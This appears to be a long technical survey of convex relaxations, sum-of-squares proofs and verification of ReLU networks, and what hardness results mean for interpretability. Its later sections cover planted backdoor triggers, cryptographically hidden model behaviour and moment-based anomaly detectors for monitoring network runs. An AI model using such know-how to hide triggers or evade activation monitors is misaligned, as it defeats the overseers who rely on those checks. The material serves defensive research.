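Relaxing several ReLUs jointly can overcome the single-unit barrier for some functions. Baader, Mueller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network computing the larger of two numbers gets exact bounds from a relaxation that relates only each unit's weighted sum to its output. The natural network for this function is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation allows an output of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

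Mao, Zhang and Vechev show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) that the bound becomes exact when the relaxation constrains the ReLU's output and x₂ jointly. These constraints imply that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ is at most 1.

But they also proved that joint treatment isn't enough in general. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with outputs

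u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The first layer outputs (u₁, u₂), and later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The first layer can output (2, 0) or (0, 2) but not (1, 1), because u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 whenever both are positive. The true minimum of the final output is 1. A relaxation that describes each layer by linear inequalities has to allow (1, 1), because that point is halfway between two possible outputs, so the relaxation's minimum is 0.

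A belief that puts half its weight on (2, 0) and half on (0, 2) is a real distribution with mean (1, 1). The error arises when the relaxation passes only the mean to the next layer, as if a run of the network could produce it. Mao and colleagues extended the result to relaxations that cover many layers at once, and checked their proofs in Lean. For any fixed fraction below 1, relaxations that cover that fraction of the layers at once have arbitrarily large error on some networks.

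Their theorem covers linear inequalities on the activations within groups of layers. A pseudo-expectation also includes averages of products across the whole network, so the proof doesn't transfer directly. In their example, degree 2 still gives a minimum of 0, because it allows the same impossible belief as for the single ReLU with a mean output of 0. Degree 4 excludes this belief and gives a minimum above 0, but it would take a further calculation to find how close that minimum is to 1.

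### What the best verifiers do now

Leading verifiers use branch and bound, which keeps a loose relaxation but divides the problem until the looseness no longer matters. The method splits on a ReLU that could be either on or off and computes new bounds for each case. For the function f, splitting at x = −1/2 and x = 1/2 leaves three intervals on which f is linear, so even the triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum. The worst-case running time is exponential, since 50 undecided units can produce 2^50 cases, but many branches end early because a crude bound is enough to settle them.

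Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that this approach, combined with fast linear bounds calculated on graphics processors, won again in July 2026. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, while the runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. The problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of the problems for that network covered only changes to a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers.

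Certification can be difficult even for networks trained to make it easy. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers, each checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of the images overall and on 14 per cent for the hardest network. That network classified 85 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 60 per cent.

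Semidefinite methods are still used, partly as a component of these faster ones. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive better linear bounds when the Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs is limited. For −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1, the usual method encloses the disc in a square and gets a lower bound of −2, while the semidefinite version gets the exact minimum, about −1.41. With n inputs, the bound improves by at most a factor of √n.

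The success of branch and bound is some evidence against keeping one global pseudo-distribution over a large network. With the same amount of computation, an analyst may learn more by splitting on a few important units and using crude bounds in each case. Wu applies a similar idea to averages, using mixtures with one Gaussian for each region of the input.

### Worst cases and averages

All these results concern the worst input in some region, but an analyst's beliefs are often about averages. An upper bound on a function is also an upper bound on its mean for any distribution of inputs in that region, but it can be a very poor estimate of that mean. For example, if x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the mean of f is exactly 1/2, while the triangle relaxation only limits f to values between −0.125 and 1.125.

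Information about the input distribution can narrow this range considerably. Suppose x is known to have mean 0. Applying the triangle conditions to averages then puts the first unit's mean output between 0.5 and 0.75 and the second's between 0 and 0.25, so the mean of f lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Actual distributions with mean 0 allow values between 1/3 and 2/3. The relaxation could therefore be tighter, but most of the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the input distribution, and raising the relaxation's degree cannot remove that part.

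Raghunathan and colleagues describe a related problem on real networks. An earlier certification method bounds the gradient over the entire input space, so its bound can be loose for a network whose gradient is small only on the data it normally receives.

Verification papers report one kind of average, the share of test images with a certificate. If 18 per cent of the test images are uncertified, an attacker could change the network's answer for at most 18 per cent of the test images. The uncertified share doesn't measure how often random changes of the same size would change the answer, because a single bad input near an image is enough to rule out a certificate.

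The competition likewise scores only proofs and counterexamples. None of these verification studies added the known moments of the inputs to a relaxation and measured how tightly it then bounded a mean or a correlation. That experiment would test pseudo-distributions as beliefs about activations more directly.

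## What integrality gaps and hardness results imply for interpretability

Relaxations give tight bounds on some trained networks and loose bounds on others. Complexity theorists have proved that the bounds must be loose on certain problems, whatever software computes them. These proofs concern graphs and systems of equations, so they matter for interpretability only if networks can encode such problems and training produces networks that do. Such networks are easy to construct, but training probably doesn't produce them often.

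### What each kind of result limits

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Deciding whether any input makes a given network fire is NP-hard, because ReLUs can compute any logical formula. Networks with feedback can be harder still. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) constructs a circuit of simple threshold units that counts through all 2^n binary numbers with n digits, so an event in such a circuit may take exponentially many steps to occur. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the problem could still be easy for most networks. NP-hardness also doesn't prevent an answer from having a short proof. An input that makes the network fire proves that such an input exists, even if it was hard to find.

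Degree lower bounds limit which proofs exist. A pseudo-expectation of degree d rules out every refutation of that degree, even one that someone could guess without searching. These results don't depend on unproved assumptions about algorithms, but they leave open whether there is a short proof of some other kind.

Average-case conjectures concern typical instances from a stated random distribution, such as random graphs with a planted clique. The evidence for them comes mainly from the failure of known algorithms and from degree lower bounds. Raghavendra and colleagues point out that, for the problems they survey, finding the structure and certifying that there is none are each at least as hard as telling structured instances from random ones.

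### Max-Cut as a network

A network with one hidden layer can compute the size of a cut in a graph. Each vertex i has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and each edge (i, j) has two hidden units, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The output is the sum of all the hidden units, so it equals the number of cut edges when every input is 0 or 1. Inputs between 0 and 1 can't raise the maximum because the output is convex, so the largest possible output is the size of the maximum cut.

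Sherali-Adams gives a poor bound on this output. Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev proved in 2009 that even at level n^δ, for some small constant δ, there are graphs where the bound is close to the total number of edges, although no assignment cuts much more than half of them. An analyst could do about as well in the worst case by using the number of edges as the bound, which is never more than twice the true maximum because every graph has a cut with at least half its edges.

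For degree-2 sum-of-squares, Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that the true maximum cut is always at least 0.878 of the bound. They turned the pseudo-distribution into a real one by taking the Gaussian with the same covariances and keeping only the signs of its variables. If two variables have correlation cos θ, their signs differ with probability θ/π, while the pseudo-distribution counts the edge as cut with probability (1 − cos θ)/2. The ratio of the first probability to the second is smallest at about 134 degrees, where it is 0.878. The real distribution's average cut is therefore at least 0.878 of the pseudo-distribution's, even when the pseudo-distribution matches no real distribution. On the triangle the angles are 120 degrees, so each edge is cut with probability 2/3 and the average cut is 2, the true maximum.

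In 2019 Raghavendra and colleagues thought higher degrees might improve on such ratios. The main reason for doubt was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns systems of constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of either variable in a pair determines the other. Khot conjectured that, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems where some assignment satisfies 99 per cent of the constraints from systems where none satisfies more than 1 per cent. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in 2026, and the proof has a certificate in Lean.

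Researchers already knew that the conjecture would make it NP-hard to approximate Max-Cut within any factor better than 0.878. The strongest earlier limit, which Kothari and colleagues cite, was 16/17, or about 0.941. Sum-of-squares of any fixed degree runs in roughly polynomial time, so unless P = NP, its ratio must be close to 0.878 on some graphs. Under the same condition, no polynomial-time algorithm can bound the largest output of every one-hidden-layer ReLU network within a factor better than 0.878. The sum-of-squares and ReLU limits are inferences from the theorem.

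The average output of the same network is trivial to find. If the inputs are fair coin tosses, it is exactly half the number of edges.

### A network that never fires

Systems of parity equations produce a much larger gap. In a 3-XOR system, each equation says whether the sum of three variables, each 0 or 1, is odd or even. The formula with four variables in the argument for pseudo-distributions was a small example. If s is the sum of the three variables, then

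ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2)

is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. Three units can therefore check one equation. For 500 equations, a last unit adds up how many hold, subtracts 499 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 if every equation holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the network has 100 input bits and someone chooses the 500 equations at random. A given input satisfies all of them with probability 2^−500. There are 2^100 possible inputs, so the probability that any of them makes the network fire is at most 2^−400. Gaussian elimination can confirm that none does by adding equations together to cancel variables until it reaches 0 = 1, which takes at most about five million single-bit operations.

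For large systems, however, low-degree sum-of-squares can't prove this. Grigoriev (2001) and Schoenebeck (2008) proved the original result, and Kothari and colleagues give a version for a random system with n variables and Δn equations. Such a system almost certainly has a pseudo-distribution of degree proportional to n/(Δ² log Δ) that satisfies every equation with certainty and gives each variable an even chance of being 0 or 1.

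With variables equal to +1 or −1, each equation fixes the sign of a product xᵢxⱼxₖ. The construction multiplies the equations in pairs, keeps each result that involves at most d variables, and repeats. It then sets the average of each product to its sign if this procedure has fixed one, and to 0 otherwise.

This could fail if the procedure derived both signs for the same product. But in a large random system, any small set of equations contains many variables that occur only once and so can't cancel. Any derivation of a contradiction therefore has to pass through a product of more than d variables, which the procedure discards. Squares also get non-negative averages. Two products are in the same group if the procedure fixes the sign of one times the other. Products in the same group are then equal up to sign, and products in different groups are uncorrelated. The average of (Σ c_S x_S)² is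 therefore a sum of squares, one for each group, where each square is that of a signed sum of the group's coefficients.

Elimination succeeds because it allows long equations. It takes few steps, but its equations soon involve dozens of variables. A degree bound limits the number of variables in each step, not the number of steps.

The pseudo-distribution over the inputs extends to the network's activations. Each hidden activation depends on only three inputs, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in them, and the extended pseudo-distribution has about a third of the original degree. Under it, every equation holds with certainty, so the last unit always outputs 1. No actual input produces that output, but the pseudo-distribution still passes every test up to a degree proportional to the network's size. The extension from equations to activations is an inference.

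The theorem describes large systems and gives no useful degree for 100 variables, where degree 4 is enough to find a contradiction. Among 500 random equations in 100 variables, about 225 pairs share two variables, and each such pair forces its other two variables to be equal or opposite. These relations form many loops, and almost certainly at least one loop is contradictory. Degree-4 sum-of-squares can detect this by combining the relations around the loop, as it did in the four-variable formula. A system with a million variables and five million equations also has about 225 such pairs, but the relations they produce rarely have a variable in common.

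### How often the network fires

Suppose an analyst treats the 500 equations as independent. The analyst would then estimate that a fraction 2^−500 of inputs make the 100-input network fire, or 2^−400 inputs in total. The true number is 0, so the estimate is almost exactly right, and the analyst can make it without searching for a proof.

A relaxation can also do well on this question if it includes what the analyst knows about the inputs. The pseudo-distribution above fixes the sign of xᵢxⱼxₖ, but for fair coin tosses this product averages 0, and adding that fact as a constraint rules the pseudo-distribution out. Since the network fires only if every equation holds, any k equations with no variables in common limit its average output to 2^−k, which is below one in a thousand for k = 10. The proof's degree is proportional to k, so searching for it with a general-purpose solver would take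 a lot of computation, but a person can write it down directly.

The gap therefore mainly makes it harder to tell whether any input can make the network fire. It has little effect on estimates of how often the network fires, provided that the analyst knows the input distribution. Knowing the distribution also lets the analyst recognise a run that fires as unusual, whereas without it firing looks normal under the high-degree belief.

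The independence estimate has the opposite weakness. Suppose someone picks a secret input and sets the parities so that this input satisfies all 500 equations. The network now has a trigger, but the estimate is still 2^−400 firing inputs. The error in the frequency is only about 2^−100, but the estimate wrongly implies that there is almost certainly no trigger. In a large system, a low-degree pseudo-distribution allows firing whether or not a trigger exists, so it never wrongly rules one out, but it also can't show that the harmless network has none. Elimination correctly determines whether each network has a trigger.

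A small change to the network makes elimination useless. If the last unit subtracts 449 instead of 499, it fires whenever at least 450 of the equations hold. Elimination shows that all 500 can't hold together, but it doesn't rule out 450 of them holding. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes elimination as brittle because it fails when noise corrupts even a small fraction of the equations. The independence estimate of about 2^−169 firing inputs is still good, since the true number is almost certainly 0.

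### Whether training produces such networks

Nothing in the training data would lead gradient descent to the network that never fires. That network outputs 0 on every input, so a network that ignores its inputs would fit the same data perfectly. To learn a secret trigger, gradient descent would need training data that includes one particular input out of 2^100. Someone could deliberately put such a trigger into the weights, but ordinary training would not find it.

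Single parities are a more realistic test. When the inputs are fair coin tosses, the parities of different sets of inputs are uncorrelated, so no fixed function can be strongly correlated with many of them. 100 inputs have 2^100 possible parities, and the part of the gradient that points towards the right one is typically at most about 2^−50 of the whole. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah made this kind of argument in 2017, and in their experiments training did no better than chance once there were 30 inputs.

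If the parity involves only three of the 100 inputs, there are 161,700 candidates, and the same calculation allows a signal of about 1/400, which is large enough to learn from. Barak, Edelman and colleagues found in 2022 that ordinary networks learn such sparse parities in a number of steps that grows roughly as a power of the number of inputs. So training could produce the part of the network that checks one equation, but this isn't evidence that it would combine thousands of such parts into a system with no low-degree refutation.

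Random networks also differ from random equations. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) studies how closely the outputs of a very wide network with random weights are related on two different inputs. In ReLU networks, the correlation grows with depth. By the paper's formula, two inputs with correlation 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.60 after three. In the 3-XOR network, by contrast, flipping one input reverses the parity in about 15 of the 500 equations.

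The correlations between a deep random network's outputs on different inputs depend on its activation function. If one subtracts about 0.4 from every ReLU's output, so that its mean is 0 for a standard normal input, these correlations shrink towards 0 and the network behaves much like a random function. The same happens with tanh. Dunbar and Aaronson analysed networks before training, so their result may not hold for trained networks. They also cite work showing that, in the worst case, someone can use cryptography to hide a model's behaviour. Hardness results are therefore more relevant to networks from an untrusted source than to networks an analyst has trained.

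### Proofs about a trained transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much proofs about a trained network improve when the people writing them understand how it works. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers then used the weights to prove lower bounds on the accuracy, trying 102 proof strategies.

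Each model's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to. The brute-force proof runs the model on every input without using this structure. The "cubic" proof uses it to show that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the other sequences made from those numbers. Shorter proofs also simplify the matrices inside the model and bound the resulting errors.

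| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Quadratic, with two parts simplified | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The refinement in the table addresses a problem that also affects relaxations. Suppose a proof requires the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but we only have time to consider two variables at once. Minimising f and g separately lets y take a different value in each, much like local beliefs that disagree where they overlap. Moving the part of g that depends only on y into the first term can avoid most of this error.

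Errors without any pattern were the hardest to bound. One matrix in the attention head consists almost entirely of a single simple component, about 620 times as strong as the next. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when the researchers simplified each of these separately, the proven bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors unless it shows that they partly cancel. For example, if 1,000 independent errors are each +0.01 or −0.01, their sum is typically about 0.3 in size, but the worst case is 10.

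These proofs concern average accuracy, so even guarantees about averages can take a lot of computation. However, the experiments tested only the researchers' own proof strategies, and no theorem rules out a short proof of 99 per cent accuracy. The number of operations in a proof is also different from its sum-of-squares degree. The results are still useful for comparing explanations, because among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter on models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for such comparisons because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple.

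### Explanations where there are no proofs

The Alignment Research Center supported this work, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that guarantees for large networks are unworkable because a proof must rule out every accidental interaction between a network's parts. That means proving a lack of structure, which is often out of reach even in mathematics. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though there is no known reason why it shouldn't.

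The alternative is to assume there is no further structure until someone points it out. Gabriel Wu applied this approach to the same transformers. Wu's explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them, and the resulting accuracy estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds. Sampling would also give an accurate estimate for these models, but not for behaviour too rare to appear in the samples.

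An explanation can be useful without being a proof. The center gives the example of a logical circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, this is 256 bits of surprise. One explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. This takes 1 bit to state and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits, though it doesn't prove that the output is always TRUE. A fuller explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. This takes 23 bits to state, leaves no surprise and is also a proof.

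Christiano and colleagues give some evidence that explanations are more common than proofs. They took a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimate they could find a convincing argument based on presumed independence for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn that the estimate depends on their judgement of what is convincing.

A valid proof is equally good whoever supplies it, but someone can also bias an estimate by choosing which valid arguments to present. For example, a sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern, is typically within about 100 of 0. Someone who calculates only the positive terms, about 5,000 of them, raises the estimate to about 5,000. Letting an opponent present the negative terms helps in this case, but not in general. If a third of the terms are +2 and the rest are −1, the terms average 0, but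 the estimate will be too high if each side calculates the same number of terms.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned this into a conjecture about circuits. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and each has a 2^−n chance of giving such an output if the circuit behaves randomly. The chance that none does is about e^(−2^n), or about 10^−445 for n = 10.

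The conjecture says that a polynomial-time verifier exists that takes a circuit C and an explanation π and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some π of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no π makes it accept.

Some circuits with the property are easy to explain. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. According to the conjecture, every other circuit with the property has some explanation too.

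The conjecture's 99 per cent threshold allows the verifier to be wrong about a few circuits, so its explanations need not be proofs. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 1/e chance of having the property, and the verifier may have to accept such circuits whether or not they have it. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, its explanations would be proofs, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP ≠ coNP, which would mean that some true statements of this kind have no short proof in any system, including sum-of-squares.

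The 3-XOR network is consistent with this view. It never fires, and when the network is large, no low-degree proof shows this. But we can predict this by counting the equations, so there is no coincidence left to explain. A degree lower bound can therefore rule out low-degree proofs of a property that a simple argument predicts. A serious counterexample would have to be a network with a very unlikely property that no short argument makes less surprising.

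The conjecture still seems to be open. The blog post *refuting NCP* predicts that it holds for compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general. *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a further assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. This could count against the conjecture as well as for it, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a verifier with a small enough error rate would make no errors, which would again give NP = coNP.

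The Alignment Research Center writes that a refutation of the conjecture might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense. Dunbar and Aaronson say a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and they propose random networks with zero-mean activation functions as a test case closer to real models. The conjecture, if true, would guarantee only that an explanation exists, not that anyone can find it.

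### Whether sum-of-squares marks the limit of fast reasoning

A degree lower bound would be stronger evidence about what analysts can do if sum-of-squares could do everything that fast reasoning can. This is close to being established for constraint satisfaction problems. Raghavendra proved in 2008 that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, a simple semidefinite program gives the best approximation that any fast algorithm can guarantee for every such problem. But the theorem concerns only worst-case guarantees, and it doesn't cover exactly solvable systems, where Gaussian elimination can solve a 3-XOR system that low-degree sum-of-squares can't.

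The case has become weaker for random problems. Researchers once dismissed Gaussian elimination as an exception because it fails with a little noise. Lattice methods, which search for short whole-number combinations of vectors, are another exception. They find some hidden structures that low-degree polynomials can't detect, but they also fail under slight noise. The low-degree conjecture, which grew out of pseudo-calibration, therefore covered only problems with added noise.

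Buhai and colleagues refuted a broad version of the conjecture in 2025. They hid the values of a random polynomial in a graph with n vertices, so that any set of up to nearly n edges looks like independent coin tosses. Methods from error-correcting codes can still detect the polynomial despite noise, in time n^(O(log n)), which is slower than polynomial time but far faster than would be possible if the conjecture held.

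Mao found a polynomial-time example in 2026, with help from ChatGPT on the proofs. The test takes a small block of the graph's adjacency matrix, extends each column with products of its entries, and uses Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended columns are linearly independent. In a random graph they almost certainly are, but in the structured graph the columns that escaped the noise come from polynomials of limited degree, and so do their products, so the extended columns can't all be independent. The test works for noise up to a small constant rate and takes time proportional to n², about as long as reading the graph. Gaussian elimination therefore tolerates noise better than it seemed to, if one transforms the data first.

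These results are about low-degree polynomials, and sum-of-squares doesn't always have the same limits. In a second example from Buhai and colleagues, low-degree polynomials of a matrix's entries can't detect a structure that can be detected from its largest eigenvalue. Degree-2 sum-of-squares can bound that eigenvalue, because if λ is the largest eigenvalue of A, then λ|x|² − xᵀAx is never negative, and every quadratic expression that is never negative is a sum of squares.

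Work on logical formulas has produced a more direct challenge. In 2018 Kothari and colleagues described the task of refuting a random formula with n variables and 50n three-variable clauses. No known algorithm took less than exponential time, and researchers often cited the failure of sum-of-squares as evidence that none could. The related Exponential Time Hypothesis held that some formulas of this type take exponential time to solve. *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models disproved the hypothesis in October 2026, and *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (Yang, 2026) adds that the proof passed a formal check in Lean.

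If the hypothesis is false, then for any fixed exponential rate, some algorithm solves every such formula faster, including the random ones. Sum-of-squares needs degree proportional to n to refute the random formulas, so it takes exponential time at some fixed rate. The degree lower bound would still hold, but it would no longer indicate how long the fastest method must take. This argument doesn't provide a practical algorithm, and refuting these formulas may still be impossible in polynomial time.

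An analyst with a network's weights can also read each one exactly, whereas noise hides part of the structure in the random problems. An algebraic method that noise would defeat might therefore work on a network that someone built from exact equations. But training usually produces only approximate versions of such equations, and the approximation errors could defeat the method just as noise does.

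## Detecting anomalous activations from their moments

Proving that no input causes bad behaviour can be very hard. An analyst who monitors a network while it runs has an easier task, which is to decide whether the activations from one particular run are normal. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* means flagging a run whose output arises for a different reason than on trusted data, even if the output looks fine. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture "airplane" either because it shows an aeroplane or because someone trained the classifier to respond to a checkerboard pattern. A planted response like this is a backdoor, and the pattern that activates it is the trigger. Most experiments use backdoors because researchers then know which runs are anomalous.

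Pseudo-distributions allow averages that no real distribution has. This is their main fault, but it matters less for detecting anomalies than for other questions. An actual run satisfies every equation that links the layers, so those equations alone can never show that it is anomalous. The analyst also needs facts about normal runs, and the danger is that these facts are too loose to exclude an anomalous one.

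### A score from the moment matrix

The detector closest to a pseudo-distribution comes from Lasserre and Pauwels (2016), in *Sorting out typicality with the inverse moment matrix SOS polynomial*. To test a run with activations x*, we look for a polynomial P of degree at most d that equals 1 at x* and is as close to 0 as possible on trusted runs. Let v(x) be the list of all monomials of degree at most d in the activations, so that P(x) = c·v(x) for some list of coefficients c. Let M be the moment matrix, the average of v(x)v(x)ᵀ over trusted runs. The average of P² is then cᵀMc. Minimising this while keeping P(x*) = 1 makes c proportional to M⁻¹v(x*), and the minimum is 1/Q(x*), where

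Q(x) = v(x)ᵀM⁻¹v(x).

Q is the anomaly score, and it is a sum of squares because M⁻¹ is positive definite. If Q(x*) is 1,000, some polynomial equals 1 at x* but its square averages only 0.001 over trusted runs, so its absolute value can be 1 or more on at most 0.1 per cent of them.

The formula uses only averages of polynomials of degree up to 2d, so it also works for a pseudo-expectation of degree 2d. Then 1/Q(x*) is the largest weight the analyst could put on the outcome x* while keeping the rest of the moment matrix positive semidefinite. This follows from linear algebra, although Lasserre and Pauwels apply the score only to real data.

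At degree 1 the score is a familiar one. Rescaling or mixing the activations by an invertible linear map doesn't change Q, so we can replace them with uncorrelated quantities z₁, …, z_p that have mean 0 and variance 1. M is then the identity matrix, and Q = 1 + z₁² + … + z_p². In the original units, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, this is

Q(x) = 1 + (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ).

The second term is the square of the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. Ranking runs by this distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data. So at this degree, a pseudo-distribution gives the same detector as a Gaussian, the simplest real distribution.

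For example, suppose two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A run where both are 1.5 scores about 3.4, but a run where they are 1.5 and −1.5 scores 46. The average score on the trusted runs is 3, the number of monomials (1, x₁ and x₂). The average equals the number of monomials at every degree, because Q is a sum of squares, one per monomial, and each square averages 1 on those runs.

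M must be invertible. If the activations include both the weighted sum x and the output y of a ReLU, M isn't invertible at degree 2, because y² = xy on every run. The analyst can leave out the monomial y² without losing information, since anomalous runs satisfy this equation too.

### Moments that don't come from data

An analyst might deduce M from the weights, as mechanistic estimates do, instead of collecting trusted runs. An M estimated this way can be close to the true one and still give badly wrong scores. Suppose two activations have the same mean and the same variance, and their difference has a true variance of 0.01 but an estimated variance of −0.01, an error of only 0.02. A run in which the two activations differ by 1 should then get a contribution of +100 to its score from the difference, but it gets −100, so a highly suspicious run looks unusually normal.

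Moving M to the nearest positive semidefinite matrix would change the estimated variance to 0, which still can't be inverted, so the analyst would also have to add a small positive amount to it. That amount determines how suspicious the run looks. The formula therefore suggests that coherent moments matter more for detecting anomalies than for estimating averages. Anomaly detection also needs good relative accuracy in the directions where activations vary least.

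### What higher degrees add

Some anomalies can't be detected at degree 1. Suppose three activations are each +1 or −1, and on trusted runs their product is always +1, with the four possible combinations equally common. Their means are 0 and no pair is correlated, so the degree-1 score is 4 for every combination, including those whose product is −1. At degree 2, the polynomial x₁x₂ − x₃ is 0 on every trusted run but 2 or −2 on a run whose product is −1. The smallest possible average square for such a run is therefore 0, and its score is infinite.

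Higher degrees require much more computation and data. A layer of 512 activations has 513 monomials at degree 1 and 131,841 at degree 2. At degree 2, M has about 17 billion entries, and inverting it takes about 17 million times as many operations as at degree 1. M also can't be inverted unless there are at least as many trusted runs as monomials. Keeping only the 20 directions in which the activations vary most reduces the number of degree-2 monomials to 231, but the method then misses anomalies in the other directions.

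Higher degrees also help only if the normal activations aren't Gaussian. For p independent standard normals, the degree-2 score simplifies to

Q = 1 + p/2 + R²/2,

where R = z₁² + … + z_p². This always ranks runs in the same order as the degree-1 score, 1 + R, so for 512 Gaussian activations the other 131,328 monomials add nothing.

Lasserre and Pauwels tested how well the score detected attacks in records of computer network traffic from a 1999 competition. Each connection had only three measurements, so degree 3 needed 20 monomials. On four of the five datasets, the results were similar to those of the methods in a 2002 comparison. In the most varied dataset, where 1.6 per cent of 5,858 connections were attacks, degree 1 did poorly. Results improved quickly at higher degrees, then fell somewhat and levelled off. This shows that higher moments can matter, but the problem was tiny compared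 with a layer of a modern neural network.

### When some of the trusted runs are bad

Sum-of-squares is more clearly useful when a fraction τ of the supposedly trusted runs are anomalous. A few extreme runs can move an ordinary average as far as an attacker likes. Let yᵢ be the activations on run i. The analyst introduces an unknown wᵢ for each run, which is 1 if the run is clean and 0 if not. The analyst also introduces unknown clean data x′ᵢ, which equal yᵢ whenever wᵢ is 1. The constraints are that a fraction 1 − τ of the wᵢ equal 1 and that the x′ᵢ have variance at most 1 in every direction. Trying every set of clean runs would take exponential time, so the analyst finds a pseudo-distribution over the unknowns and uses its average value of the mean of x′ as the estimate.

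This estimate comes with a guarantee if the truly clean data also have a variance of at most 1 in every direction. Let δ be the difference between the mean of x′ and the true mean in some direction. The two datasets differ on at most a fraction 2τ of the runs, and the average square of their difference is at most 4 + δ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

δ² ≤ 2τ(4 + δ²), so δ² ≤ 8τ/(1 − 2τ).

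If 1 per cent of the runs are bad, the mean is off by at most 0.29 in any direction, however many activations there are. Each step in deriving this bound has a low-degree sum-of-squares proof, so the bound holds for the pseudo-distribution even if no real choice of clean runs matches it. Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer, and independently Samuel Hopkins and Jerry Li, introduced estimators of this kind in 2017. They obtained smaller errors when sum-of-squares proofs also bound the higher moments of the clean data.

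The pseudo-distribution here describes uncertainty about which runs are clean, not about how a network's activations depend on one another. Its success is therefore only indirect support for using pseudo-distributions to model those dependencies.

### A hidden direction

The unfavourable result comes from *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024). The paper considers the task of telling standard normal samples in n dimensions from samples that are standard normal in every direction except a hidden one. In that direction, the values follow another distribution A, whose first k − 1 moments match those of a standard normal.

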